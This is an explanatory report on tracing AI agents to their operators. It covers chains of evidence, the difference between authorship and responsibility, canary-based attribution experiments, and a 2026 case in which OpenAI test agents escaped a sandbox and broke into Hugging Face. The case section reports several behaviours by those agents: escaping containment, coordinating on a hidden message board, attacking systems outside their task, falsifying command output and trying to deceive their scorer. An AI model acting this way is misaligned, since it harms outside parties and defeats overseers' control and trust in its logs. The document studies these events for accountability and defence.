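# What tracing an AI agent to its author or owner can and cannot establish

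## What it means to trace an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, and most writers who speak of an agent's "owner" mean the operator. To trace an agent is to work back from something it did to the model, account, person or permission behind it. People who want to complain, sue or stop an agent often need such a trace, because agents send mail and fill in web forms through the same channels as everyone else, and few of those channels require them to name their operators. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that an operator doesn't have to do anything special to stay anonymous.

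Suppose a woman receives forty messages in one week demanding payment of a debt she does not recognise. They come from an unfamiliar address and don't include a company name. Whenever she replies, at any hour, she gets an answer within seconds, so she suspects an agent. Eight links connect what she can see to what she wants to know: the act, the agent software, the model, the session, the account, the legal person, the permission and the responsibility.

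### From the message to the person

The act is the message, and the best evidence of it is what she already holds, which is the text, the times and the routing data in the headers. Her mail service may hold a little more, such as the internet address the mail came from. Investigators can ask an internet company which subscriber was using an address, but Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay on tracing computer intrusions, that the company may have kept its logs only briefly or may share one address among many customers. Operators of agents can also rotate addresses and use proxies, so Chocron and colleagues expect an address to identify a hosting company at best. Response times and vocabulary may confirm that she is dealing with an agent, but not whose agent it is.

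The agent software behind the messages holds the instructions, keeps the memory and calls the tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, the copy that works for one particular user with its own history and tools. Many operators may use the same product, so a tracer who recognises the product still has to find the instance. The instance's log would be the natural evidence, and the operator usually has it. Even the log may not be enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's part in it, so the auditor can see what executed the call but not where the task came from.

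The model is the trained network that the software queries for each next step. Outsiders can sometimes recognise it by a fingerprint (a habit or statistical pattern in its output) or a watermark (a hidden statistical signal that its developer adds). Both are evidence of which model wrote the messages, but neither can identify one customer among the many who use that model.

If a company runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, that company is the provider (some papers say "vendor"), and it holds the next two links, the session and the account. A session is one continuous run of model calls, and the account is the customer record to which the provider bills them. The provider logs each call against an account, so anyone who finds the right session can identify the account with little extra work. Finding the session is harder, because a complaint that "some agent" sent unpleasant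 messages gives the provider nothing to search for among millions of sessions. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a canary, a distinctive signal in content the agent will read, which the provider can then look for in its logs.

An account may also cover many people. A software firm can build a messaging product on a provider's model, and all its customers then act under the firm's one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for firms that build on its models, recommends that they attach a stable code for each end user to their requests. The code is optional, and OpenAI asks firms to create it by scrambling the user's username or email address. OpenAI can then group one end user's requests, but it needs the firm's records to link the code to a name.

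Someone has to connect the account to a legal person, either a human being or a corporation, because an agent is not a legal entity and nobody can sue it. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent or its actions to such a person. The obvious evidence is the provider's customer file. OpenAI's report on government requests for late 2025 lists a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history among the data other than conversations. Under OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2025), US authorities need a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent to get those data, and a warrant or equivalent to get the conversations, except in emergencies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction between content and account data.

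Such requests are becoming common. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account data alone and disclosed some data in 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. In the following six months it received 620, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The woman herself would have to go through a civil court, and OpenAI promises to notify the user, where the law allows, before it discloses anything in a civil case.

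The name in a customer file can still be the wrong one, for example when someone has used a stolen login. Lin compares this to a car that killed a pedestrian. The fact that the car belongs to John Doe does not show that he was driving. Some services have only a pseudonym on file.

Correctly identifying the person behind an agent does not establish what that person allowed it to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents may do, defines a grant as the part of a user's authority delegated to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. The survey stresses that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a list of debtors does not necessarily have permission to write to them. The evidence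 of what the person allowed consists of instructions, approval records and the access tokens that services checked. The operator and those services hold most of it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that users issue a digital authorisation that lets the receiving side verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which human the agent acts for, and what that human has permitted. The woman in the example has no such authorisation to check, and she may wait some time for one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a 2026 concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, lists how to bind agents' actions to human authorisation among its open questions, and it leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project.

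The last link, responsibility, differs from the others because no log contains it. A court, regulator or platform has to decide who should answer for the act. Chan and colleagues note that an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company that employs them might each bear a share. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) wanted to spread responsibility further, across builders, integrators, platforms and users. They also saw value in rules, such as strict liability, that settle in advance who answers for which part.

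A tracer does not always have to follow the links in order. If the messages give a bank account for payment, the bank may be able to name the account holder even if nobody has identified the model or session. An agent's tasks can also reveal its operator, for example if it books appointments for a single household.

### Four claims that come apart

People who report that they have "traced" an agent may be making a claim about which model or product produced the text or action (authorship), who runs the agent (ownership), who permitted the act (authority), or who answers for it (responsibility). Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false.

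Suppose an analyst shows that a provider's model wrote the forty messages, and the woman concludes that the provider is harassing her. The analyst's claim about authorship is true, but her conclusion about ownership is false because one of the provider's customers runs the agent.

Suppose next that the provider's records lead to a debt-collection agency, and that the agency does run the agent. It had limited the agent to two messages a week per debtor, and a scheduling fault let the agent send forty. Here the agency owns the agent and did not permit what it did. (The agency may well have to answer for the fault all the same, which is one more reason to keep permission and responsibility apart.)

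In another version of the case, the account belongs to a student whom a stranger paid to register in the student's own name and approve whatever the agent asked for. The student gave the permission, but the stranger devised the scheme and ought to answer for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which describes China's national identity system for agents and was written by people involved in building it, calls such a student a straw principal. The system would be working correctly if it led investigators to the student. The paper therefore distinguishes a "definite" legal person from a responsible one, and concedes that reaching the responsible person can take a further step outside the system.

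Responsibility is harder to assign when an outsider hides instructions in a web page that turn an agent reading it against a third party. Chocron and colleagues regard the operator's account as technically responsible for the session and the outsider as the proximate cause. Better logs would help answer, but not settle, the legal question of whether the operator should also be liable for leaving the agent vulnerable.

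Investigators of computer crime dealt with much of this before agents existed. Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible, and warns that knowing one does not necessarily reveal the next, although it often supplies clues. Lin does not treat permission separately, presumably because a human intruder mostly does what he means to do, but does mention subordinates who go further than their leader wanted. This is ordinary with agents, because the operator states a goal, the program chooses the steps, and the operator may learn of a step only when somebody complains. Establishing what the operator intended is a further, separate inquiry.

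### Agent attribution, defined

Chocron and colleagues formally define agent attribution as the task of using an observed interaction that an AI agent produced to "determine the operator responsible for deploying the agent". Their abstract describes a narrower task, finding the responsible account at the company that hosts the model. Their method does the narrower task by returning a ranked list of candidate sessions and the accounts behind them. Someone must still identify the operator from the account, which is difficult when accounts are shared, logins are stolen, or straw principals are used.

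The definition also explains why the problem has lasted. The victim has seen the behaviour but cannot see the provider's logs, and the provider does not know which logs matter. A requesting authority, meaning any body with permission to ask, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, has to match the victim's account to the logs.

Computer scientists also use "attribution" to mean finding what caused a failure when the agent's owner is already known. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and had people mark the agent and the step that caused each failure. When they tried to automate this, their best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, and the best result for the exact step was 14.2%. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026)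 searches the record of what an agent did before a given action for the earliest step that committed the agent to it. Both start from a complete log, which the woman with forty messages doesn't have. If she had one, she would probably already know the operator. Once a trace succeeds, though, an operator who wants to show that the agent exceeded its instructions will need this kind of attribution to find the step where it did.

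### Hits and false alarms

Many tracing methods are statistical tests, and two rates describe their accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of marked cases that the test finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked cases that it wrongly flags. If a provider's test finds 96 of 100 sessions that contain a planted signal and flags 150 of 10,000 sessions that don't, its true-positive rate is 96% and its false-positive rate is 1.5%. These rates are close to what Chocron and colleagues measured on synthetic chat conversations.

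The chance that a flagged session is the right one depends on both figures and on how many sessions the provider has to search. If 2,000 sessions were active in the relevant minutes, the test will very likely flag the right one, but it will also flag about 30 of the other 1,999. An investigator who picked one flagged session at random would be right about once in 32 tries. With 100 sessions, there would be only one or two false alarms, and the test would be far more useful. So a 1.5% false-positive rate does not mean that a flagged customer is 98.5% likely to be the right one.

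### Hosted and self-hosted models

Sessions and accounts exist at a provider only if a provider runs the model. When someone uses a hosted model, the model calls pass through the provider's computers and leave records there, even if that person controls everything else, including the agent's code, its instructions and the server it runs on. This is also true of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, if the operator rents them from a hosting service such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI.

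An operator who downloads the parameters and runs the model on their own machines leaves no such records, and the only person who might have logs is the one the tracer is looking for. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method, arguing that even sophisticated attackers tend to accept a provider to get a more capable model. When an operator does run the model themselves, the tracer has no provider session or account to follow and has to identify the legal person through the mail service, the company that rents out the server, the bank, or the machine itself if the police can seize it.

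## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not who ran them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its newest models could attack software. The two companies shared no tracing scheme, so the case shows how far a skilled investigation can get without one.

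Hugging Face recovered a record of the agents' activity from 9 to 13 July, which included access to its production systems from 11 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming an operator. On 18 and 19 July, OpenAI's staff found signs that agents had escaped a test environment. They connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the connection the next day.

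### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face did very well at establishing what the intruder had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events to establish a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Its own AI agents did most of this work, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which a smaller victim might not have had the equipment or staff to do.

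The forensic summary that followed on 27 July, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions and describes where the record came from. The agents worked from a program they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the internet. While shutting the intruder out, Hugging Face copied some of the agents' logs from that outside machine and matched them against its own. Much of the detail therefore came from logs on a computer that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, and Hugging Face would have had less evidence if the agents had deleted them.

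Hugging Face also thought the intruder had built on a harness (the program that gives a model tools and keeps it working) of the kind security researchers use. That was a good guess, since the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but many people use such software.

Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the agents. The disclosure offers two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safety rules. Only a hosted model would have left a provider's logs to search. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models internally with safeguards switched off, so neither description was right. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An investigator who compared the agents' behavior with that of models on the market might well have found no match.

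The other leads would have identified only other victims, because the agents used logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, the Modal customer's program, and a storage account whose owner's password had leaked. Modal's role was also easy to misunderstand, and Hugging Face had to amend its account of the intrusion to make clear that the intruder had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

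Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), Hugging Face called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the agents, but Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. On 20 July, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an agent with no known owner.

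### How the two companies made the link

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company first contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI evidently did not yet suspect its own agents.

Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. Agents had triggered the alert when they began attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events from the Hugging Face attack.

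On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from the outside storage account the agents had used. They told Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. The developer Simon Willison, who assembled a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, 2026).

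OpenAI's report confirms the story but concludes more cautiously that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. That caution makes sense because Hugging Face had also started replacing secrets as a precaution, so a cancelled credential did not by itself prove that the intruder had taken it. Two further matches made the case much stronger. Hugging Face had found the same storage account in its own evidence, along with the hostname of the OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the test environment and through which the agents had reached the internet.

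Even the hostname was not conclusive on its own, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI might have left the same trace. OpenAI could rule that out from its records of the test runs.

The published dates differ slightly. Willison puts OpenAI's first enquiry on 16 July. Reuters, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people, dates the first communication to around 20 July, perhaps without counting the earlier customer enquiry. Its sources also say that staff spotted clues in the logs on 18 and 19 July, which fits OpenAI's account if the clues showed only that agents had escaped. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The detailed account of the 20 July exchange comes from OpenAI, and the outside researchers it invited in did not examine how it had investigated.

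### Divided evidence

The intrusion was hard to trace mainly because the evidence was divided. Hugging Face held the record of the intruder's actions, OpenAI held the record of the runs, and neither company could connect the two alone. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap and use the Hugging Face intrusion as their example. They point out that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

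OpenAI had some of its evidence well before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board, where agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was probing the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package server. They repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. All this was evidence of agents misbehaving inside OpenAI, but none of it pointed to Hugging Face.

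After 16 July the difficulty was that the public disclosure named neither the storage account nor the hostname. If Hugging Face had already found them by then, privately sharing these details with the large AI companies might have ended the search days earlier, since OpenAI would have recognised its own server. When two organisations each hold part of the evidence, a single string that appears in both sets of records can connect the two. The shared strings in this case were accidental, whereas the canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose would plant one deliberately.

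Once the two companies' evidence was combined, OpenAI's part changed the picture of what had happened. In its summary, Hugging Face refers to "the agent". But two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, material no victim could have had.

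METR also reached a different conclusion about motive. Hugging Face had inferred, mostly from the agents' actions, that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. In this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's own report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR's account has more direct support because it draws on what the models wrote while they were working. However, its investigators warn that, to read so much material, they relied heavily on AI tools, which are often unreliable.

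OpenAI's records were also flawed. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Faked output distorts the account of what a run did but doesn't obviously change which run it was, so the attribution to OpenAI is more reliable than any single line in the transcripts.

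### Did ordinary investigation work?

Two competent security teams compared notes and traced the intrusion within four days of the disclosure, so the system arguably worked. Chocron and colleagues largely accept this. They consider existing methods sufficient for individual incidents, but each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and they expect agents to produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. They compare the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, which adds technical detail to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. The comparison is loose, but describing a known flaw is surely easier than finding an unknown operator.

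The concession may be too generous, because the conditions for this investigation were unusually favorable. The provider and the operator were the same company, so no one had to link a customer account to a person or get a court order. OpenAI also had a reason to search its logs, because agents were attacking its own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, it is not clear what would have prompted a search, since the news from Hugging Face had only led OpenAI to ask about its own data. When OpenAI found stolen credentials, it called the company they belonged to, and it publicly disclosed its role the next day.

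A malicious operator does none of this. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. In such a case the provider still has logs, but the operator is a customer who doesn't want the provider to read them. If the intruders had run an open-weight model on their own machines, there would have been no second company to compare findings with. The woman with the forty debt messages is even worse off, because she has no forensic team and no one is likely to contact her about a leaked password.

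The intrusion was traced to OpenAI a week after Hugging Face had stopped it without knowing whose it was. OpenAI continued its ExploitGym runs until the alert on 19 July led staff to stop them, and the agents running that day were using signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. A trace on 13 July might have prevented that second episode.

Other victims may have traces that they cannot connect to anyone. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

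### The dispute over blame

After the agents were traced to OpenAI, the argument moved to whether the intrusion was the agents' doing or the company's. On 22 July, the German broadcaster DW published an article by Fatimah (2026) under the headline "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue". OpenAI (2026) had not used the word "rogue" in its statement the day before. It had called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said that it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off to measure what they could do.

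Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an agent acting on its own takes some of the pressure off the company. Cools said that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought the hack was almost entirely self-directed and showed more autonomy than any earlier use of a language model in a cyber operation. Shea-Blymyer compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the door and going away for the weekend.

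These two views conflict less than they appear to, because Shea-Blymyer is describing who chose the steps and Cools is describing who set up the conditions. Later evidence favours Cools on the conditions. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue, which the public learned about only in August, seems at least as important as the missing safeguards.

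Cools's claim that the agents did as they were told is less well supported. OpenAI told them to exploit the software in the test, not to break into another company, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The exact wording of the prompt might help show how much the instructions encouraged this, but OpenAI left it out of its report, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

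Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread far beyond what its creator, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had planned when he released it in 1988. A jury convicted Morris under the same law. However, Morris released his program onto the internet himself, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in, and a prosecutor would have to deal with that difference in intent. Schneier also suggested that the same break-in would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If so, people can judge the same act differently depending on whom it is traced to, which is another reason to identify the right party.

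The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other state attorneys general had by then asked the company to preserve internal documents. None of them had to find out whose agents were involved, because OpenAI had already said the agents were its own.

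## Finding the account with planted signals

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies could link their records only because the agents accidentally left traces. The canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues creates such a link deliberately by planting a signal that the provider can later find in its logs.

Investigators have searched a provider's records by content without planting anything. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes a case in which an undercover US agent was chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse websites. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. A search warrant then asked OpenAI for the account behind two specific prompts, and OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet of data. That worked because the suspect had quoted his own prompts. When an operator reveals nothing, investigators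 can plant a canary and search for its text instead.

### The four steps

The requesting authority first works out how the agent takes in content, which might be through email, web pages or files on a server. It then lists signals that would look natural there. Chocron and colleagues call this list the universe and write its size as n. The authority picks k signals from the list at random, keeps its choice secret, and puts them in something the agent will read. For the woman with the forty debt messages, that would be her next few replies.

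The authority then notes when the agent read the content. It usually won't know which company hosts the model, so it sends every participating provider the same request, containing the k chosen signals, a threshold m and a narrow time window around the moment of reading. The window has to allow for queueing delays and for clocks that disagree.

Each provider counts how many of the k signals the model received in each session active during the window, then ranks the sessions with at least m signals. The window keeps the search manageable, because the work depends on how many sessions were active then and hardly at all on the size of the whole log. The search runs inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.

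Finally, the provider acts on the ranked list. It can warn the customer, slow or suspend the account, or pass the candidates to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

This reverses how providers handle requests today. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but under the protocol the authority is asking which account it is. OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* warns that the company may be unable to find an account from a name, internet address or phone number alone, and the woman has little more than that. The warrant still got an answer, but Pfefferkorn could not tell how well OpenAI can search for a prompt when nobody names an account, or how far back it can look.

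### Reaching the agent

The authority can plant a canary directly if the agent accepts messages from outside, as a chatbot, a support address or a phone line does. This is easy in the woman's case because the authority can help write her reply, and the agent answers her within seconds, so the authority will know almost exactly when the agent read it.

Many harmful agents don't take messages. An agent that scans servers or copies websites chooses where to go next, so the authority has to plant a signal there before the agent arrives. Chocron and colleagues call this indirect injection, and its difficulty depends on how easily an investigator can predict the agent's path. An agent that harasses one person, or queries one service in a loop, keeps returning to the same place. An agent that works through a company's staff directory or a range of network addresses follows a sequence, so the authority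 can plant signals in the next few entries. Sometimes only the type of target is predictable, and then the authority has to plant signals widely and wait. Each signal needs a trigger, such as an alert when something opens a file, to record the time of reading.

A wrong guess wastes the authority's time but doesn't implicate anyone, because a canary that the agent never reads can't appear in its session. We don't know how often authorities would guess right, because none of the experiments tested it. The nearest evidence comes from Tracebit, a company that sells an older kind of canary, a decoy that raises an alarm when an intruder touches it. Its *AI agents vs canaries* describes 951 attack runs on a cloud environment by agents built on ten leading models. In 95.9% of runs, the decoys raised an alarm before the attack succeeded. Agents evidently pick up planted material once they are inside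 a system, but Tracebit placed its decoys in the environment that the agents were told to attack, so nobody had to predict where the agents would go next.

Decoys can also provide evidence about an attacking agent's model and software. The fake services in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) infer both from the agent's behaviour, but they don't identify the account behind it.

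### Exact strings

A lexical canary is a distinctive string that the provider finds by exact matching. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. A filename, a case number or a long random identifier would also work. Almost no other session will contain the same string, so one canary is enough, and both k and m can be 1.

The string has to reach the model unchanged, and ordinary software often changes it. A phone agent may turn speech into text before passing it to the model. *Auto Review* (2025) draws on 9,456 real calls about patients' insurance benefits, in which reference numbers and similar alphanumeric details were the most prone to transcription errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem with names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses in telecom and retail calls.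 In some of those calls, the system failed to recover even when customers spelled out their names. These errors are easy to miss because, as *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) explains, a transcript can read well and still contain a wrong identifier. The usual measure of transcription quality counts a wrong digit about the same as a missing "the", but an exact search for RMA-7T4Q19 fails if one digit is wrong.

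Summaries do similar damage. A browsing agent may condense a page before passing it on, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that condensing tends to discard specific values and exceptions first and keep the general pattern. Long-running agents also summarise their own history. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), when the context is nearly full, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and other widely used products ask a model to summarise the work so far, then discard the original and continue from the summary.

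Chocron and colleagues list an agent condensing its own history among the things that destroy exact strings. This is probably a smaller threat than a summary made before the model reads anything, because the provider has normally already logged the earlier calls with the string intact, and the search window covers the moment when the agent first read it.

Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, tried a sturdier kind of exact mark. They hide a cryptographic identifier in a document's text, for instance by replacing ordinary spaces with lookalike characters. In another version, a language model writes a decoy document and the identifier steers its choice of words. In their tests they recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and clean-up, with no false positives. Because they aim to catch stolen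 documents on the way into an AI service, the service checks every upload for a valid identifier before its model reads the document, whereas a provider in the protocol of Chocron and colleagues searches only on request. The hidden identifier would not survive the document being read aloud over the phone or summarized either.

### Signals carried by meaning

A semantic canary is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, so it should survive a change of wording. For conversations, the canaries come from a set of 30 writing habits, such as offering bodily feelings as evidence ("my gut tells me"), dropping in Latin phrases, giving needlessly exact figures, and dating every event to the minute. The authority could rewrite the woman's replies to show five of these habits. For web pages, the set has 28 kinds of content and layout, including sports-club news, casino promotion and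 library catalogues, and a language model works the chosen kinds into an existing page.

To find a habit, which a string search cannot detect, the provider runs a classifier that scores each session for each chosen property. The classifier can use the session's text or the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing that text. Providers already use similar tools to spot misuse as it happens. Chocron and colleagues suggest keeping what the classifier needs in a short-lived cache, so the authority would have to make its request quickly.

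A single habit, such as quoting Latin, doesn't identify anyone because many people share it, so the authority relies on a combination of signals. It tries to choose signals that are neither rare nor very common, because a very rare one would look out of place and a very common one would carry little information. Chocron and colleagues build a universe by having a language model propose many candidate properties. A second model, Claude, then checks 500 ordinary items from the same setting for each property, and the researchers keep the properties in the middle of the frequency range.

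Some arithmetic shows how much the combination helps. In the hacking tests described below, an ordinary session triggered the classifiers for about 6 of the 28 web properties on average. Take a session that shows exactly 6, and suppose that the authority has picked 5 of the 28 at random and requires 4 of them. The chance of a false match is

(C(6,4) × C(22,1) + C(6,5)) / C(28,5) = 336 / 98,280 ≈ 0.3%,

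where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a session that shows 18 of the properties, the same sum gives about 40%. False matches will therefore come mostly from sessions that contain a bit of everything. The measured false-positive rate in that setting was 3.6%, ten times the figure for an average session, which is what one would expect if some sessions show far more properties than others.

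### What the experiments did

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, write about 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges on everyday topics in 41 scenarios. To mark a conversation, they had a language model rewrite one user message for each chosen signal while keeping the topic and meaning. They measured false positives on about 180,000 unmarked conversations. The generation prompt asked for ordinary, helpful exchanges with no sales pitch or pressure to buy, so the conversations have little in common with correspondence about a disputed debt.

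For the web, they marked 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, and compared them with roughly 200,000 unmarked pages from the same archive. Each page stood in for a session. A real session would also contain the operator's instructions, other pages and the model's own earlier output, which could add or bury signals.

The hacking tests used a working agent that ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, another small open-weight model. It had up to twenty turns to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable website. There were fifteen exercises, and each attempt counted as one session. GPT-4o-mini rewrote an exercise's front page to carry the semantic signals, but had to leave the forms and links the agent needed unchanged. Another 300 sessions had no signals, and half of these were used to set the classifier's thresholds and half to measure false positives.

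### Results when nobody tries to evade

The search for exact strings found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking exercise. This mostly confirms that string search works, because the analysis of the unfiltered hacking sessions counted only strings that had reached the model.

The web tests were more informative, because a string on a web page has to get through the software that turns the page into text for the model. Chocron and colleagues ran marked pages through several common extraction tools. Tools that follow fixed rules kept almost all the strings, and extraction by a language model kept each string more than 60% of the time. These figures cover only the eight best performers among thirty types of string, so a carelessly chosen one would do worse. They advise putting the string where the agent's software is likely to keep it,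 such as in a filename or the visible text of a page. They also found that search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, but their largest batch was 13,000 documents, which is a modest test of their claim that the method suits large providers.

The main results for semantic canaries use five planted signals (k = 5), with a different threshold for each setting.

| Setting | Unmarked cases tested | Signals required (m) | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases flagged |
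|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | about 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The search finds similar shares of marked cases, but its false alarm rates differ widely. For web pages, requiring all five signals instead of four cuts false alarms from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. Planting more signals eases this trade-off. With nine signals planted and four required, the search found 99.4% of marked conversations.

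A small follow-up, the unsigned and undated *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, reports similar results. It used 200 marked and 200 unmarked synthetic chats and a cruder, keyword-based detector. When the chats were not rewritten, the detector found every marked chat at every threshold. It wrongly flagged 14% of unmarked chats when one signal was enough and none when it needed two. Zero out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

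The hacking result is the weakest of the three. At k = 5 it rests on only 28 marked sessions. The search found 27 of them, and a standard confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 82% to 99%. With only 150 unmarked sessions, one extra false match raises the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. Two choices may also have made the result look better. Chocron and colleagues rejected any rewritten page on which their detector found none of the planted signals, which removes some cases that a provider would have missed. They also chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed, as they acknowledge.

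The planted signals may also have hindered the agent, which solved 46% of unmarked exercises but only 21% of those marked with five signals. Chocron and colleagues attribute swings of this size to small samples, and the agent solved 50% when the pages carried three signals. The mix of exercises also differed between the runs. Still, an authority would want to know whether marking a page hinders an agent, because the agent might leave before it has read enough.

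In both the web and the hacking tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length. A longer text gives a classifier more chances to find any given property, so part of the success on marked pages may come from the extra words. The false-positive rates may also be too low, because real agents can work for hours in one session, and a long ordinary session would probably set off more of the classifiers than the short sessions in the test.

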